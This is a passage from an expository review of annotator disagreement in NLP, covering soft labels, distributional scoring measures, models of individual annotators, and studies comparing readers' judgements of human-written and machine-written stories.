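The researchers also tried a stricter test, keeping a label and reason only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted them. Alpha then rose to 0.69, but this was partly inevitable because the test removes minority readings, such as one that convinces only the annotator who proposed it. When annotators withdraw their own reasons, that is better evidence of a mistake than when others reject them. Still, some annotators may have given up a good reason after seeing that others had chosen differently, and a stubborn annotator may keep a bad one.

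Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether unpopular labels tend to be errors. An earlier project had collected 100 crowd workers' answers to the same items. Of the 100 labels in the new dataset that those workers had chosen least often, only 35 were errors by the researchers' test. Deleting all 100 would therefore have removed 65 labels that the annotators who gave them still defended. The method hasn't yet had a similar test on stories, where annotators' reasons may be harder to judge.

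The narrative competition asked annotators which of the three aspects had contributed significantly to each choice, but the answers help little. Annotators ticked the abstract theme in 98.6% of cases, so disagreements about it were rare, but they were about as frequent as chance would produce. Alpha was 0.05 for theme, 0.07 for course of action and 0.11 for outcomes. Two people who both tick "theme" may also have different themes in mind, and a written reason would show the difference.

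### Looking for stable differences between readers

Researchers can also check whether annotators differ consistently across items. In *ARGUS*, seven students labelled 620 posts and comments from an online debating forum for whether each contained a story. Their agreement was only 0.40 (Fleiss's kappa). The researchers ranked the students by strictness (how rarely they found a story), then randomly split the texts into two halves and ranked the students again on each half. The order was the same in both halves. If the students had been equally strict, the chance of the two orders matching would have been 1 in 5,040.

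So the disagreement was at least partly systematic. The researchers conclude that it reflects meaningful differences in perspective, but a student who had misread the definition of a story would also have been consistently strict or lenient. They also sorted the students into two groups, within which kappa was 0.50 and 0.61. This is weaker evidence, because they grouped students who agreed with each other, which would tend to raise agreement within groups even if the differences were accidental.

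*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that the four annotators of the inference dataset also differed in how often they used each label. An item's label may therefore depend on which annotator received it.

Disagreement isn't always stable, however. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) examines how people connect two sentences when no word such as "because" joins them. One passage says that the planet has no room for two factions that both want to rule it, and then that one of them must give way. "Must" could mean that one of them ought to yield or that one inevitably will. Ten crowd workers labelled each passage, using an average of 6.3 of the 29 available labels. A model trained to imitate individual workers predicted their choices 84% of the time with five broad classes, but only 44% of the time with seventeen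 narrower ones.

Some of this drop is expected, since there are more ways to be wrong with seventeen classes. But Yung and colleagues also found that workers were inconsistent on passages that required a lot of thought. They attribute much of the disagreement to difficulty, whereas disagreement about hate speech often follows people's beliefs and identities. Many questions about stories resemble the workers' task. Readers who disagree about why one event led to another may hold different views of a character, or they may have struggled with a complicated paragraph and guessed differently.

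### Modelling belief and reliability separately

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) bring these possibilities into one statistical framework, borrowing from survey research and psychological testing. They describe the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t as

Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

The first two terms describe what the annotator believes, with μⱼ as the interpretation people generally share and δᵢⱼ as this annotator's lasting departure from it. The other terms describe how reliably the annotator expresses that belief. An item may be hard for everyone (βⱼ), an annotator may be habitually careless or biased (ρᵢ), and anyone may be tired or distracted on a particular occasion (σᵢⱼₜ).

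Suppose Ben from the earlier examples, who loves ornate prose, marks a plain story as the worse of two. His taste belongs in δ. A habit of choosing whichever story comes first would belong in ρ, and a single misclick would belong in σ. The simplified Dawid–Skene estimate has no δ, so it counts Ben's taste as an error.

Separating the terms takes more data than most projects collect. Chew and colleagues used the inference dataset, which has both labels and later judgements of the reasons for them. They defined an error either as a label that differed from the consensus or as one whose reason the annotator later rejected. By the first definition, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. By the second, they were about a third lower. People apparently stood by their readings of ambiguous items even when others disagreed. The first result follows partly from how the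 researchers defined ambiguity, though. They called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, and on such items someone is likely to differ from the consensus.

They also analysed who accepted whose reasons. If the task has one truth, they argue, most of the variation in acceptance should come from the items, because some confuse everybody. If annotators have their own truths, more of it should come from the people who wrote the labels and from particular pairs who regularly accept or reject each other's reasons. They conclude that the dataset fits individual truths better.

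Their figures seem to support a more mixed conclusion. The variance was 0.94 between items, 0.02 between the people who wrote the labels and 0.23 between pairs, which does not match the pattern they had described for individual truths. The largest variance, 1.16, was between the people judging the reasons, some of whom accepted reasons much more readily than others. These judges may have differed in leniency but read the items the same way. All these estimates are based on only four annotators.

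Chew and colleagues say that such patterns are evidence for several truths, but not proof of them. Two annotators may regularly agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training, and experts may regularly disagree with novices because the experts are right.

### Instructions that invite or forbid personal judgement

Disagreement is easier to interpret if researchers decide in advance what they want from annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own beliefs, so the resulting dataset is a survey of opinion. Prescriptive instructions ask them to apply one belief, which the guidelines set out in detail. A researcher studying how people understand hatred would want descriptive instructions, while a company training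 a model to enforce its own rules would want prescriptive ones.

To compare them, the researchers randomly split 60 annotators into three groups and had every annotator label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Do the posts meet the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
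| Do the posts meet the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators agreed no more when given a short definition than when asked for their personal feelings. They agreed only when detailed guidelines settled most of the questions in advance. The kappa of 0.78 shows that people could apply these guidelines consistently, but different guidelines might have produced equally high agreement on different labels.

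Disagreement also means different things under the two kinds of instruction. Under prescriptive instructions, it shows that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and researchers can fix either problem. *Let Guidelines Guide You*, a 2024 proposal for prescriptive annotation, would have annotators record the guideline behind each label so that researchers could see where two people had applied different rules. Röttger and colleagues point out that, under descriptive instructions, a disagreement may be either a genuine difference of belief or a mistake.

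They warn that many datasets fall between the two, and the narrative competition is an example. Its guidelines name three aspects of similarity, as prescriptive guidelines might, but leave their weights to intuition. The organisers wanted this because they thought many ideas of what matters in a story were equally valid. They then scored every system against one answer per triple.

A prescriptive version could have told annotators to compare outcomes first and use theme only to break ties. Agreement would probably have risen, but the labels would have measured a narrower kind of similarity. A descriptive version would have needed many more annotators. If 21% of people prefer the less popular story, the chance that at least one annotator chooses it is 38% with two annotators and 91% with ten. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's beliefs about each item takes dozens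 or even hundreds of annotators.

*LitVISTA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further towards a single answer. Its annotators read chapters of novels and gave each event word a role. An "impulse" moves the plot forward, a "resonance" elaborates on it without moving it forward, and a "pause" suspends time to intensify the moment. In the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the White Rabbit's running is an impulse, and Alice's considering whether to make a daisy chain is a pause. The first labelled word, "tired", is also an impulse, although a reader could reasonably take Alice's tiredness as background.

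Two annotators assigned the roles independently, with an agreement score of 0.49. Another pair marked which events depended on which, and their agreement was 0.76. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to literary interpretation, which allows several plausible readings of an event's role. Two more annotators then settled the disagreements to create what the paper calls a gold standard.

The researchers tested language models against these labels. When given the event words and asked only for the roles, GPT-5.2-pro got an F1 score of 0.45. The researchers interpret such results as evidence of systematic deficiencies in how models understand narrative, but some answers marked wrong may be other plausible readings. A model that treated Alice's tiredness as background would lose credit even if one of the two original annotators had read the sentence the same way.

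## Training and scoring with every reader's label

Suppose ten people read a story, and six call its ending sad while four call it hopeful. A majority vote labels the ending "sad" and discards the other four answers, while a soft label records all ten answers as 60% sad and 40% hopeful. The label researchers use can change which of two models scores higher.

### How a soft label changes the loss

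Most classifiers assign a probability to each possible answer. Researchers usually train them with cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to the answers in the label:

loss = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the label that goes to answer k, and qₖ is the model's probability for that answer. A majority label gives "sad" a share of 1 and "hopeful" a share of 0.

| Model's prediction | Loss against the majority label | Loss against the soft label |
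|---|---|---|
| 99% sad, 1% hopeful | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 60% sad, 40% hopeful | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The confident model has the lower loss against the majority label because that label leaves out the hopeful readers. Against the soft label, its loss is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 4.61 = 1.85, nearly all of it from giving only 1% to the answer that four readers chose. The other model's loss of 0.67 is the lowest possible for this ending, because cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted shares equal the readers' shares.

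Training on soft labels pushes a model towards the split among readers, rather than towards certainty as majority labels do. Training on ten copies of a story, each with one reader's answer, has the same effect as using soft labels because the average of the ten losses equals the soft-label loss.

Readers may also find an ending both sad and hopeful. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, therefore treat each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question and record the share of annotators who chose it. Three annotators labelled 1,677 roughly sentence-long pieces of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, choosing up to three of eight emotions for each. In one piece, the old man eats raw fish to keep up his strength: "Chew it well, he thought, and get all the juices." One annotator chose disgust, anger and anticipation. Another chose anger and anticipation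 and wrote in "determination". Counting only these two, the soft label is 100% for anger, 100% for anticipation and 50% for disgust. It leaves out determination, which wasn't one of the eight emotions.

### Scoring a predicted distribution

Cross-entropy is awkward as a final score because the loss is infinite if a model gives an answer zero probability and even one reader chooses it. Researchers can replace the zero with a tiny number, but the score then depends on which number they pick. For this reason, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) avoided cross-entropy as a main score in *What Majority Labels Hide*. They also tested language models that could only predict zero, one, two or three votes out of three, so a predicted probability could be exactly zero.

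They used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. For the confident model it is |0.60 − 0.99| + |0.40 − 0.01| = 0.78, and for the other model it is 0. The maximum distance is 2. With two possible answers, half the distance is the model's error on each share, which is 39 percentage points for the confident model.

Other researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages the two distributions and measures how far each lies from that average:

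JSD = ½ Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ ln(qₖ/mₖ), where mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ)/2

The confident model scores 0.14 on this measure, which runs from 0 to 0.69. The measure is never infinite, but its values are harder to interpret.

Both measures ignore the order of ratings. If every reader gave a story four stars, a model that predicted all three-star ratings and one that predicted all one-star ratings would both have a Manhattan distance of 2. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far the predicted ratings have to move along the scale to match the readers' ratings, so it would be 1 for the first model and 3 for the second.

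Researchers can also have a model predict each reader's answer and count the errors. A model can do badly on this test even if it correctly predicts the share of readers who give each answer. Suppose six of ten readers answer "sad" and four answer "hopeful". If the model predicts "hopeful" for four of the readers who said "sad", and "sad" for everyone else, it gets the shares exactly right but is wrong about eight of the ten readers.

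### Predicting each reader

The older approach, which Dawid and Skene began, estimates each annotator's reliability to find one hidden true label. Two designs from 2022 dropped the hidden label. Davani and colleagues gave a shared language model a separate output for each annotator. *Jury Learning*, by Gordon and colleagues, predicted individual votes from information about the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic group. Users could then choose a jury and see its predicted verdict. A publisher of children's books, for instance, might want a jury mostly of parents.

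*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works and describes how the field has developed since. Giving each annotator a separate output becomes impractical when thousands of annotators each label a few items. Many newer models therefore represent each annotator as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which they adjust during training and combine with their representation of the text.

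According to the survey, the most successful models use partial pooling, which shares information across annotators without treating them as identical. If Ben has rated only five stories, a model trained on his ratings alone will probably treat chance variation as his taste, while a model that pools everyone's ratings will predict the average reader's response. A partially pooled model starts from what readers have in common and moves towards Ben's own pattern as he rates more stories.

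It can take many labels to recognise an annotator's pattern. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* tested whether a classifier could tell which of four annotators had written a label and its explanation. The classifier was right 57% of the time from one annotation and 96% of the time from an average of fifty, compared with 25% for guessing.

Annotators' inconsistency also limits how accurate such models can be. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If the questions were yes-or-no and everyone slipped at random at the same rate, about 15% of answers would be slips, and even a model that always predicted each annotator's settled view would get those answers wrong.

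An annotator's age, gender or nationality is of limited help in predicting their labels. The survey reports that such traits can affect judgements of toxic language but don't consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging word similarity. Models that receive demographic details during training seem to use them largely to recognise individual annotators. Xu and Jurgens warn that a model trained on few examples from a group may reproduce a stereotype of that group.

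### The 2025 competition on learning with disagreements

Learning with Disagreements is a series of competitions for models of this kind. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label each annotator gave, or both. The competition used four datasets, none of which consisted of stories.

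The table gives the errors in predicting individual annotators' labels. For irony and inference, the error is the share of wrong predictions. For the two rating tasks, it is the average distance from the annotator's rating, as a fraction of the scale. The baseline always predicted the most common label in the training data.

| What annotators judged | Items | Annotators | Baseline | Opt-ICL | twinhter |
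|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.228 |
| Whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 500 | 4 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL, by Sorensen and Choi, ranked first overall in both tasks. They trained a large language model on more than 40 other datasets with a lot of human disagreement, then on each competition dataset. To predict an annotator's label, they put as many of that person's earlier labels as possible into the prompt. The second-placed team, DeMeVa, also used examples of each annotator's labels. The third-placed team, twinhter, trained a much smaller model on pairs of a text and an annotator, and did best at predicting individuals on the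 two small datasets.

All three teams produced their distributions by predicting each annotator's label and counting the predictions. With this method, Opt-ICL had a Manhattan distance of 0.422 on irony, compared with 0.518 for the baseline.

Predicting individual annotators' labels was much harder on the irony data, where only Opt-ICL clearly beat the baseline, and by less than three percentage points. The organisers suggest that the large number of annotators may be the reason. The low errors on the last two datasets may be hard to repeat elsewhere, because the three leading systems used the annotators' written explanations of their labels, and most projects collect only the labels.

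Results on annotators' traits were mixed here too. Opt-ICL's predictions depended heavily on examples of each annotator's earlier labels, while demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, McMaster, found that including annotators' nationality and ethnicity improved its smaller model.

Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show how well a system would predict a new annotator's labels. The inference labels came from the first round of the dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, before annotators had reviewed their reasons. A system could therefore score well by predicting labels that annotators later withdrew.

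### Does training on every label improve a model?

Some evidence from narrative data suggests that training on every reader's label helps. *ARGUS* trained one model on the share of seven students who thought each text contained a story, and another on the majority label. It then scored both against the majority label on 124 new texts. The model trained on shares reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the other, and classified about eight more texts correctly. The labels may not explain the whole gap, because the two models were also built on different pretrained networks, each chosen as the best for its type of label.

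Results were more mixed in Ohman and Koufakou's study of Hemingway's novel. Hard labels could give the best F1, while soft labels gave probabilities closer to the spread of the annotators' choices. The hard labels included every emotion that any annotator had chosen, so this comparison didn't test soft labels against majority voting.

Bazaid and Zubiaga made a closer comparison, though on YouTube comments. Three native speakers of each of three Arabic dialects judged whether comments were sexist, for a total of 6,731 labelled comments. The researchers trained the same two language models on majority labels, soft labels and individual annotators' labels. Average F1 was nearly the same for all three, between 0.751 and 0.755. The average Manhattan distance fell from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with individual labels. However, only 5 of the 16 separate comparisons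 showed a statistically clear difference, and in one of those the distance rose.

Soft labels usually moved predictions closer to the annotators' labels on comments that had divided them and further away on unanimous ones, a trade-off the averages don't show. A model can produce this pattern by becoming less confident about every comment, without learning which ones people disagree about. The best model scored 0.67 at ranking divisive comments above unanimous ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple model based on word frequencies scored up to 0.60.

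Soft labels probably help most when the data is more ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found a larger benefit on the more ambiguous of two image datasets. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), the task was to find arguments that leave a step unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit cases. The model found 61% of these when trained with majority labels and 71% when trained with soft labels. The two versions of the model also differed in their training objective, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

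So the evidence on narrative text concerns soft labels. The per-annotator and trait-based systems in the competition, and those of Bazaid and Zubiaga, predicted judgements of sarcasm, irony, paraphrase, inference and sexism, mostly about very short texts. Upravitelev and colleagues used personas for narrative similarity that resemble trait-based models, but the personas represented invented readers, and the researchers scored them against a single label.

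### How many readers a soft label needs

If a share p of all readers would call an ending sad, the standard error of an estimate from n randomly chosen readers is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true share of 60%, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five readers and 5 points with 100. With only five readers, a 60–40 split will often look like near agreement, and almost a third of the time most of the five will call the ending hopeful.

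Sampling error also affects scoring. A model that correctly predicted 60% would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 from the answers of five random readers, and about 0.08 from those of 100. The irony dataset had about five annotators per item, so no system could have been expected to get close to zero. Researchers can still compare systems over many items, because sampling error affects all of them, but they shouldn't treat the distance as a measure of the model's mistakes alone.

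Having only a few labels per story does less harm in training than in testing, because a model can learn from many similar stories at once. A researcher who can pay for 1,000 labels might reasonably collect five for each of 200 training stories. To test whether a model can predict how readers divide over a particular ending, the researcher would do better to collect 100 labels for each of ten stories.

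The formula also assumes that the annotators are a random sample, which they rarely are. The three who annotated the Hemingway novel were women in their mid-twenties, all native English speakers in the same research group. Adding a hundred more people like them would give a precise estimate of how such people read the novel, but we might still learn little about how retired fishermen read it.

### What the shares leave out

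Suppose the ten readers also split six to four over a second story. The same four people may have called both endings hopeful, which would suggest a lasting difference in outlook, or mostly different people may have called the second one hopeful. The soft labels are the same in both cases.

*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) shows that different patterns of disagreement about a passage can produce the same label proportions. In one example, two annotators choose fear and the third chooses anticipation. In another, one annotator chooses both emotions, the second chooses only fear, and the third sees no emotion. Both examples give two-thirds for fear and one-third for anticipation, but only in the first does an annotator choose anticipation instead of fear.

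Having each annotator's separate labels for the novel helped distinguish these patterns. When one annotator chose fear, another chose anticipation about one and a half times as often as usual. But each annotator used the two labels together less often than chance would predict, so they seem to have treated fear and anticipation as alternatives.

Missing answers also make agreement hard to measure. One of the three annotators labelled only 184 of the 1,677 pieces. If researchers count the blanks as "no emotion", this person's F1 agreement with the most active annotator is 0.08. On the 184 labelled pieces alone, it is 0.39. Öhman and colleagues caution against treating 0.39 as a corrected version of 0.08, because the other two annotators also agreed more on those pieces.

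Soft labels also preserve mistakes. If one of ten readers skipped the last page and guessed "hopeful", that guess makes up 10% of the label. Researchers therefore need to separate errors from careful readings first, but *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that spam filtering can itself distort the distribution of labels. A filter that rejects people for disagreeing with the majority would remove careful readers who chose "hopeful" along with the one who guessed.

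### When a majority label is enough

Majority labels work better for questions with one answer that most annotators are likely to know, such as the name of a story's narrator. If each annotator has a 90% chance of being right, a soft label would train the model to give about 10% of its probability to wrong names, while the majority of five independent annotators would be right about 99% of the time.

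A majority label can also be reasonable for an open question if someone has to choose a single answer. Six of the ten readers called the ending sad and four called it hopeful, so a library catalogue with room for one word would contradict fewer of them by printing "sad". That label records a decision about what to print, so a model's matching it doesn't show that the hopeful readers were wrong.

In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) propose using majority labels for questions on which Krippendorff's alpha is at least 0.667 and comparing label distributions for the rest. For TikTok posts about a German state election, annotators met this threshold on whether a post was political (0.81) but not on whether it was intolerant (0.48). The ranking of models changed with the kind of question. The largest model in one family matched the medium-sized one at recognising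 political posts but was considerably further from the annotators' distribution of labels on intolerance.

The rule is convenient, but alpha alone can't show whether a question has one correct answer. If annotators disagreed about the narrator's name, soft labels would only preserve their mistakes. Researchers should first decide whether the question has one answer, then use alpha to check whether the annotators behaved as expected.

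Researchers can put off choosing a label if they keep each annotator's answers, because they can calculate a majority or soft label from those answers at any time but can't recover the answers from a majority label. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 argument-quality datasets and found individual annotations for only 24.

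## Whose standard decides whether a story is good

A researcher who keeps every reader's rating still has to decide whose ratings to use. This choice seems to matter a great deal when comparing human and machine writers. Readers prefer the machine's stories in some studies and almost always prefer the human's in others. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that much of this conflict comes from genuine differences in what readers value.

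### A separate model for each reader

Marco and colleagues combined five public datasets containing 1,471 short stories and film synopses and the ratings of 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text, including average sentence length, vocabulary variety, how much the mood varies, how many kinds of rhetorical device it uses, and how predictable its words are to a language model.

They then tried to work out which features mattered to each reader. Because the datasets used different scales, they added up each reader's ratings of a story and rescaled the total:

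preference = (S − Sₘᵢₙ) / (Sₘₐₓ − Sₘᵢₙ)

Here S is the total the reader gave this story, and Sₘᵢₙ and Sₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest totals that reader gave any story. Each reader's favourite story therefore gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0, however strict the reader is.

Next, they paired up the stories that a reader had scored differently and subtracted one story's features from the other's. For example, if Ben prefers a story whose sentences average 25 words to one whose sentences average 12, his preferred story's sentences are 13 words longer on average. For each reader, they trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from these differences which of two stories the reader would prefer. They then recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

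This gave them 17 numbers for every reader. They ran a clustering program on these numbers alone, and it sorted the readers into two groups. The first consisted mostly of business students and crowd workers, whose forests relied on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The second consisted mostly of critics and professional writers, whose forests relied more on the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences, rhetorical devices and mood. Creative writing students appeared in both groups. Marco and colleagues conclude that the idea of a universal standard for good writing may be an oversimplification.

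They also calculated how often readers preferred the machine's text in four of the datasets.

| Readers | Human writers | Machine writers | Preferred the machine's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Authors of synopses in public film databases | One small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| Creative writing students | Authors of five stories written to one prompt | Twelve language models | 23.0% |
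| Critics, editors and scholars | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| Professional writers, teachers and literary agents | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

The paper gives no rate for the fifth dataset, HANNA.

### Different readers judged different stories

Expertise may not be why the more expert readers in the table seem to like machine writing less, because the human writers and the machines also change from row to row. The business students read synopses of about 80 words, half of them lightly edited from sites such as Wikipedia, while the professional writers read full stories from the *New Yorker*, one of the most selective magazines in the world. The business students might also have preferred the *New Yorker* stories if they had read them.

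Two of the datasets suggest that the stories affect the judgments at least as much as the readers do. HANNA's crowd workers were not literary experts, and the clustering program mostly grouped them with the business students. Yet they rated the human stories higher than the machines' on every criterion, probably because the generators were weak. The creative writing students judged accounts of a fight between a pterodactyl and the hero of the novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. They preferred the machine's version only 23% of the time, but that figure covers twelve models of very different ability. The best model, GPT-4, got higher average ratings than the human writers on most qualities.

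The criteria differed too. For the business students, a synopsis's total included readability and understandability as well as creativity. The machine's synopses did better on most qualities, but the human ones were slightly ahead on creativity and might have won if the researchers had counted only that. For the professional writers, a story's total was the number of yes-or-no tests it passed.

The two groups of readers may also be partly a product of the datasets. A forest can only rely on a feature that varies among the stories a reader has rated. In the critics' dataset, the mood varied far more in Pron's synopses than in GPT-4's (0.91 against 0.36 on the paper's measure), so anyone who preferred Pron, for whatever reason, would appear to care about mood. In the business students' dataset the gap was much smaller (0.62 against 0.48), so their forests were less likely to rely on mood. The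 students and critics might have ended up in opposite groups if each had rated the other's dataset.

The ten creative writing students could have been an exception, since they were all in one dataset and still split between the two groups. But each student read only 13 of the dataset's 65 stories, so they mostly read different ones. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations, and that finding what causes a preference would require changing one feature at a time.

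A simpler check is to include both kinds of reader in one study, as *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) did. When the AI had only simple instructions, the experts preferred the human writing, whereas many everyday readers preferred the AI's, according to the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026). This is better evidence that expertise matters. But after the researchers trained the AI on real authors' books, even the experts often preferred its writing. The experts' preference therefore depended on which AI they were judging, so we can't infer from a 2023 rate what experts would think of a different system.

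Readers don't always prefer a story by an acclaimed author. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave 20 people two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by Alberto Moravia without saying who had written them. The readers rated the two AI stories slightly higher, but with so few readers and only one story by Moravia, this is weak evidence about either Moravia or ChatGPT-4o.

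### Seven readers and the same sixty pairs

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) avoids the problem of different readers judging different stories by having all seven readers judge every story. The researchers tested whether reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, write deeper fiction. They gave several models 20 premises and asked for stories of about 500 words. In one premise, a robot has killed a human and insists that its victim was not human.

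This produced 60 pairs, each with one story by a reasoning model and one by an older or non-reasoning model. Twenty pairs compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and forty compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, using two settings for how long GPT-5 reasoned. The readers were English and psychology undergraduates chosen from 70 applicants. For each pair, they picked the better story on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, and then overall. They didn't know which model wrote each story and couldn't declare a tie.

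| Comparison | Overall votes for the reasoning model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic reasoning length, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43% to 78% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 46% to 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27% to 58% |

The intervals are wide because there were only seven readers and twenty pairs per comparison. All three include 50%, so the study doesn't show that readers preferred either model overall in any comparison.

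The readers hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.070 across the six questions. Two readers gave the same answer 53.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Agreement was highest on empathy (0.186), which Yang and Jin had listed among the more personal criteria, and lowest on narrative complexity (0.018).

Readers in an earlier study agreed much more when they rated 97 older stories on the same five qualities. The intraclass correlation for an average of five readers was 0.60 in that study and would be about 0.27 in this one. The older collection included stories by weak models, so its stories differed more in quality. The earlier readers also rated each story from one to five, while the new readers chose between two stories. The lower agreement therefore doesn't show that the new readers were worse judges.

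### Was the disagreement structured?

The researchers attribute the low agreement to differences in taste rather than carelessness. But readers who find two stories equally good and have to choose one will also produce an alpha near zero, so this interpretation needs other evidence.

The best evidence is how often each reader chose the reasoning model. One reader chose it for 80% of the pairs (48 of 60) and another for 36.7%. Tossing a coin for each pair would give at least 48 less than twice in a million attempts, so the first reader evidently had a steady preference for something the reasoning models did. In 12 of the study's 18 analyses (three comparisons, each on six questions), support for the reasoning model varied more between readers than between pairs.

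The readers also seemed to weigh the five qualities differently. For two readers, engagement and authenticity best predicted the overall choice, while two others gave weight to most of the qualities. For six of the seven readers, at least one quality matched the overall choice well, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. The researchers argue that random answers would not produce such consistency. That is true if each question is answered separately, but a reader who picked a story at random and chose it for all six questions would get a perfect kappa.

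The readers' comments are more convincing. In one pair of stories, the god of a neglected shrine gives a parting gift to a woman who has visited every year since childhood. One reader found the first story more engaging because it followed the stages of her life straightforwardly. Another preferred the second because it went deeper into the god's character and made the woman's death more profound. The group split four to three. Both reasons are relevant to the stories, and neither reader seems to have missed what the other liked.

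The researchers also checked that readers worked at a steady pace, and that leaving out any one reader changed the overall result by at most 4.1 percentage points. The leave-one-out check does little to rule out careless readers, because removing someone who answered at random would have changed the result by only about one point. One reader took a median of 108 seconds per pair, which is very fast for reading about 1,000 words and answering six questions. The researchers kept this reader's answers partly because the reader was an English student with experience as a professional reader.

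All seven readers agreed on the better story in three pairs, twice choosing the reasoning model's story and once DeepSeek-V3's. The researchers offer this as evidence that readers still agree when the difference in quality is clear. But seven people choosing by coin toss would all agree on about one pair in 60, and on three or more pairs about 7% of the time, so three agreements alone are weak evidence. Their comments also help, because in the pair where everyone preferred DeepSeek-V3's story, readers praised its imagery and dialogue and complained that the other story took too long to reach the premise.

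A single reader can prefer different stories on different criteria. In a pair written to the instruction "Hide something from your reader until the very end", all seven readers chose GPT-4o's story for empathy, but five chose GPT-5's for engagement and five chose it for complexity. Five of the seven preferred GPT-4o's story overall. Reporting only that GPT-4o won this pair would be misleading, because GPT-5 would have won if the researchers had asked only about engagement.

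### Evidence for shared standards

The professional writers, teachers and agents in the last row of the first table provide evidence that literary judgement is not mostly personal, although these results may suggest it is. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) recruited them for *Art or Artifice?* to test a method that relies on experts' collective judgement.

The method adapts the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which measure the number, variety, originality and detail of a person's ideas. Eight writers and teachers proposed 126 ways of measuring these qualities in a story, and the researchers reduced these to 14 yes-or-no tests. One test is whether a story avoids clichés, and another is whether it has both a surface meaning and a subtext. Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants" would pass the second, because a couple's conversation about other things implies that they are discussing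 an abortion.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 one-sentence plot summaries of 12 *New Yorker* stories. From each summary, each model wrote a story and then expanded it until it was within 200 words of the original's length. Ten new experts judged the stories without knowing who wrote them. Three of them read each group of four stories (the original and the three models' versions), applied all 14 tests to each story, and explained every answer.

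On average, the *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's 30%, GPT-4's about 28% and GPT-3.5's 9%. When the experts ranked the four stories in a group by personal preference, they put the *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time. They agreed moderately on individual tests (average Fleiss's kappa of 0.41) and more strongly on how many tests a story passed (correlation of 0.69).

People with different jobs and tastes therefore reached much the same verdict, as Hume expected of qualified judges. But the gap in quality was very large, which makes agreement easier. Judging these stories was more like Hume's comparison of Milton with Ogilby than a choice between two good writers. The design may have widened the gap, since the human authors had developed their own ideas, while the models had to work from a summary of someone else's and then lengthen the result. The models are also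 several generations old. The experts' agreement shows that they shared a standard for telling these two kinds of story apart, but we can't infer from it how well they would have agreed if all 48 stories had come from the *New Yorker*.

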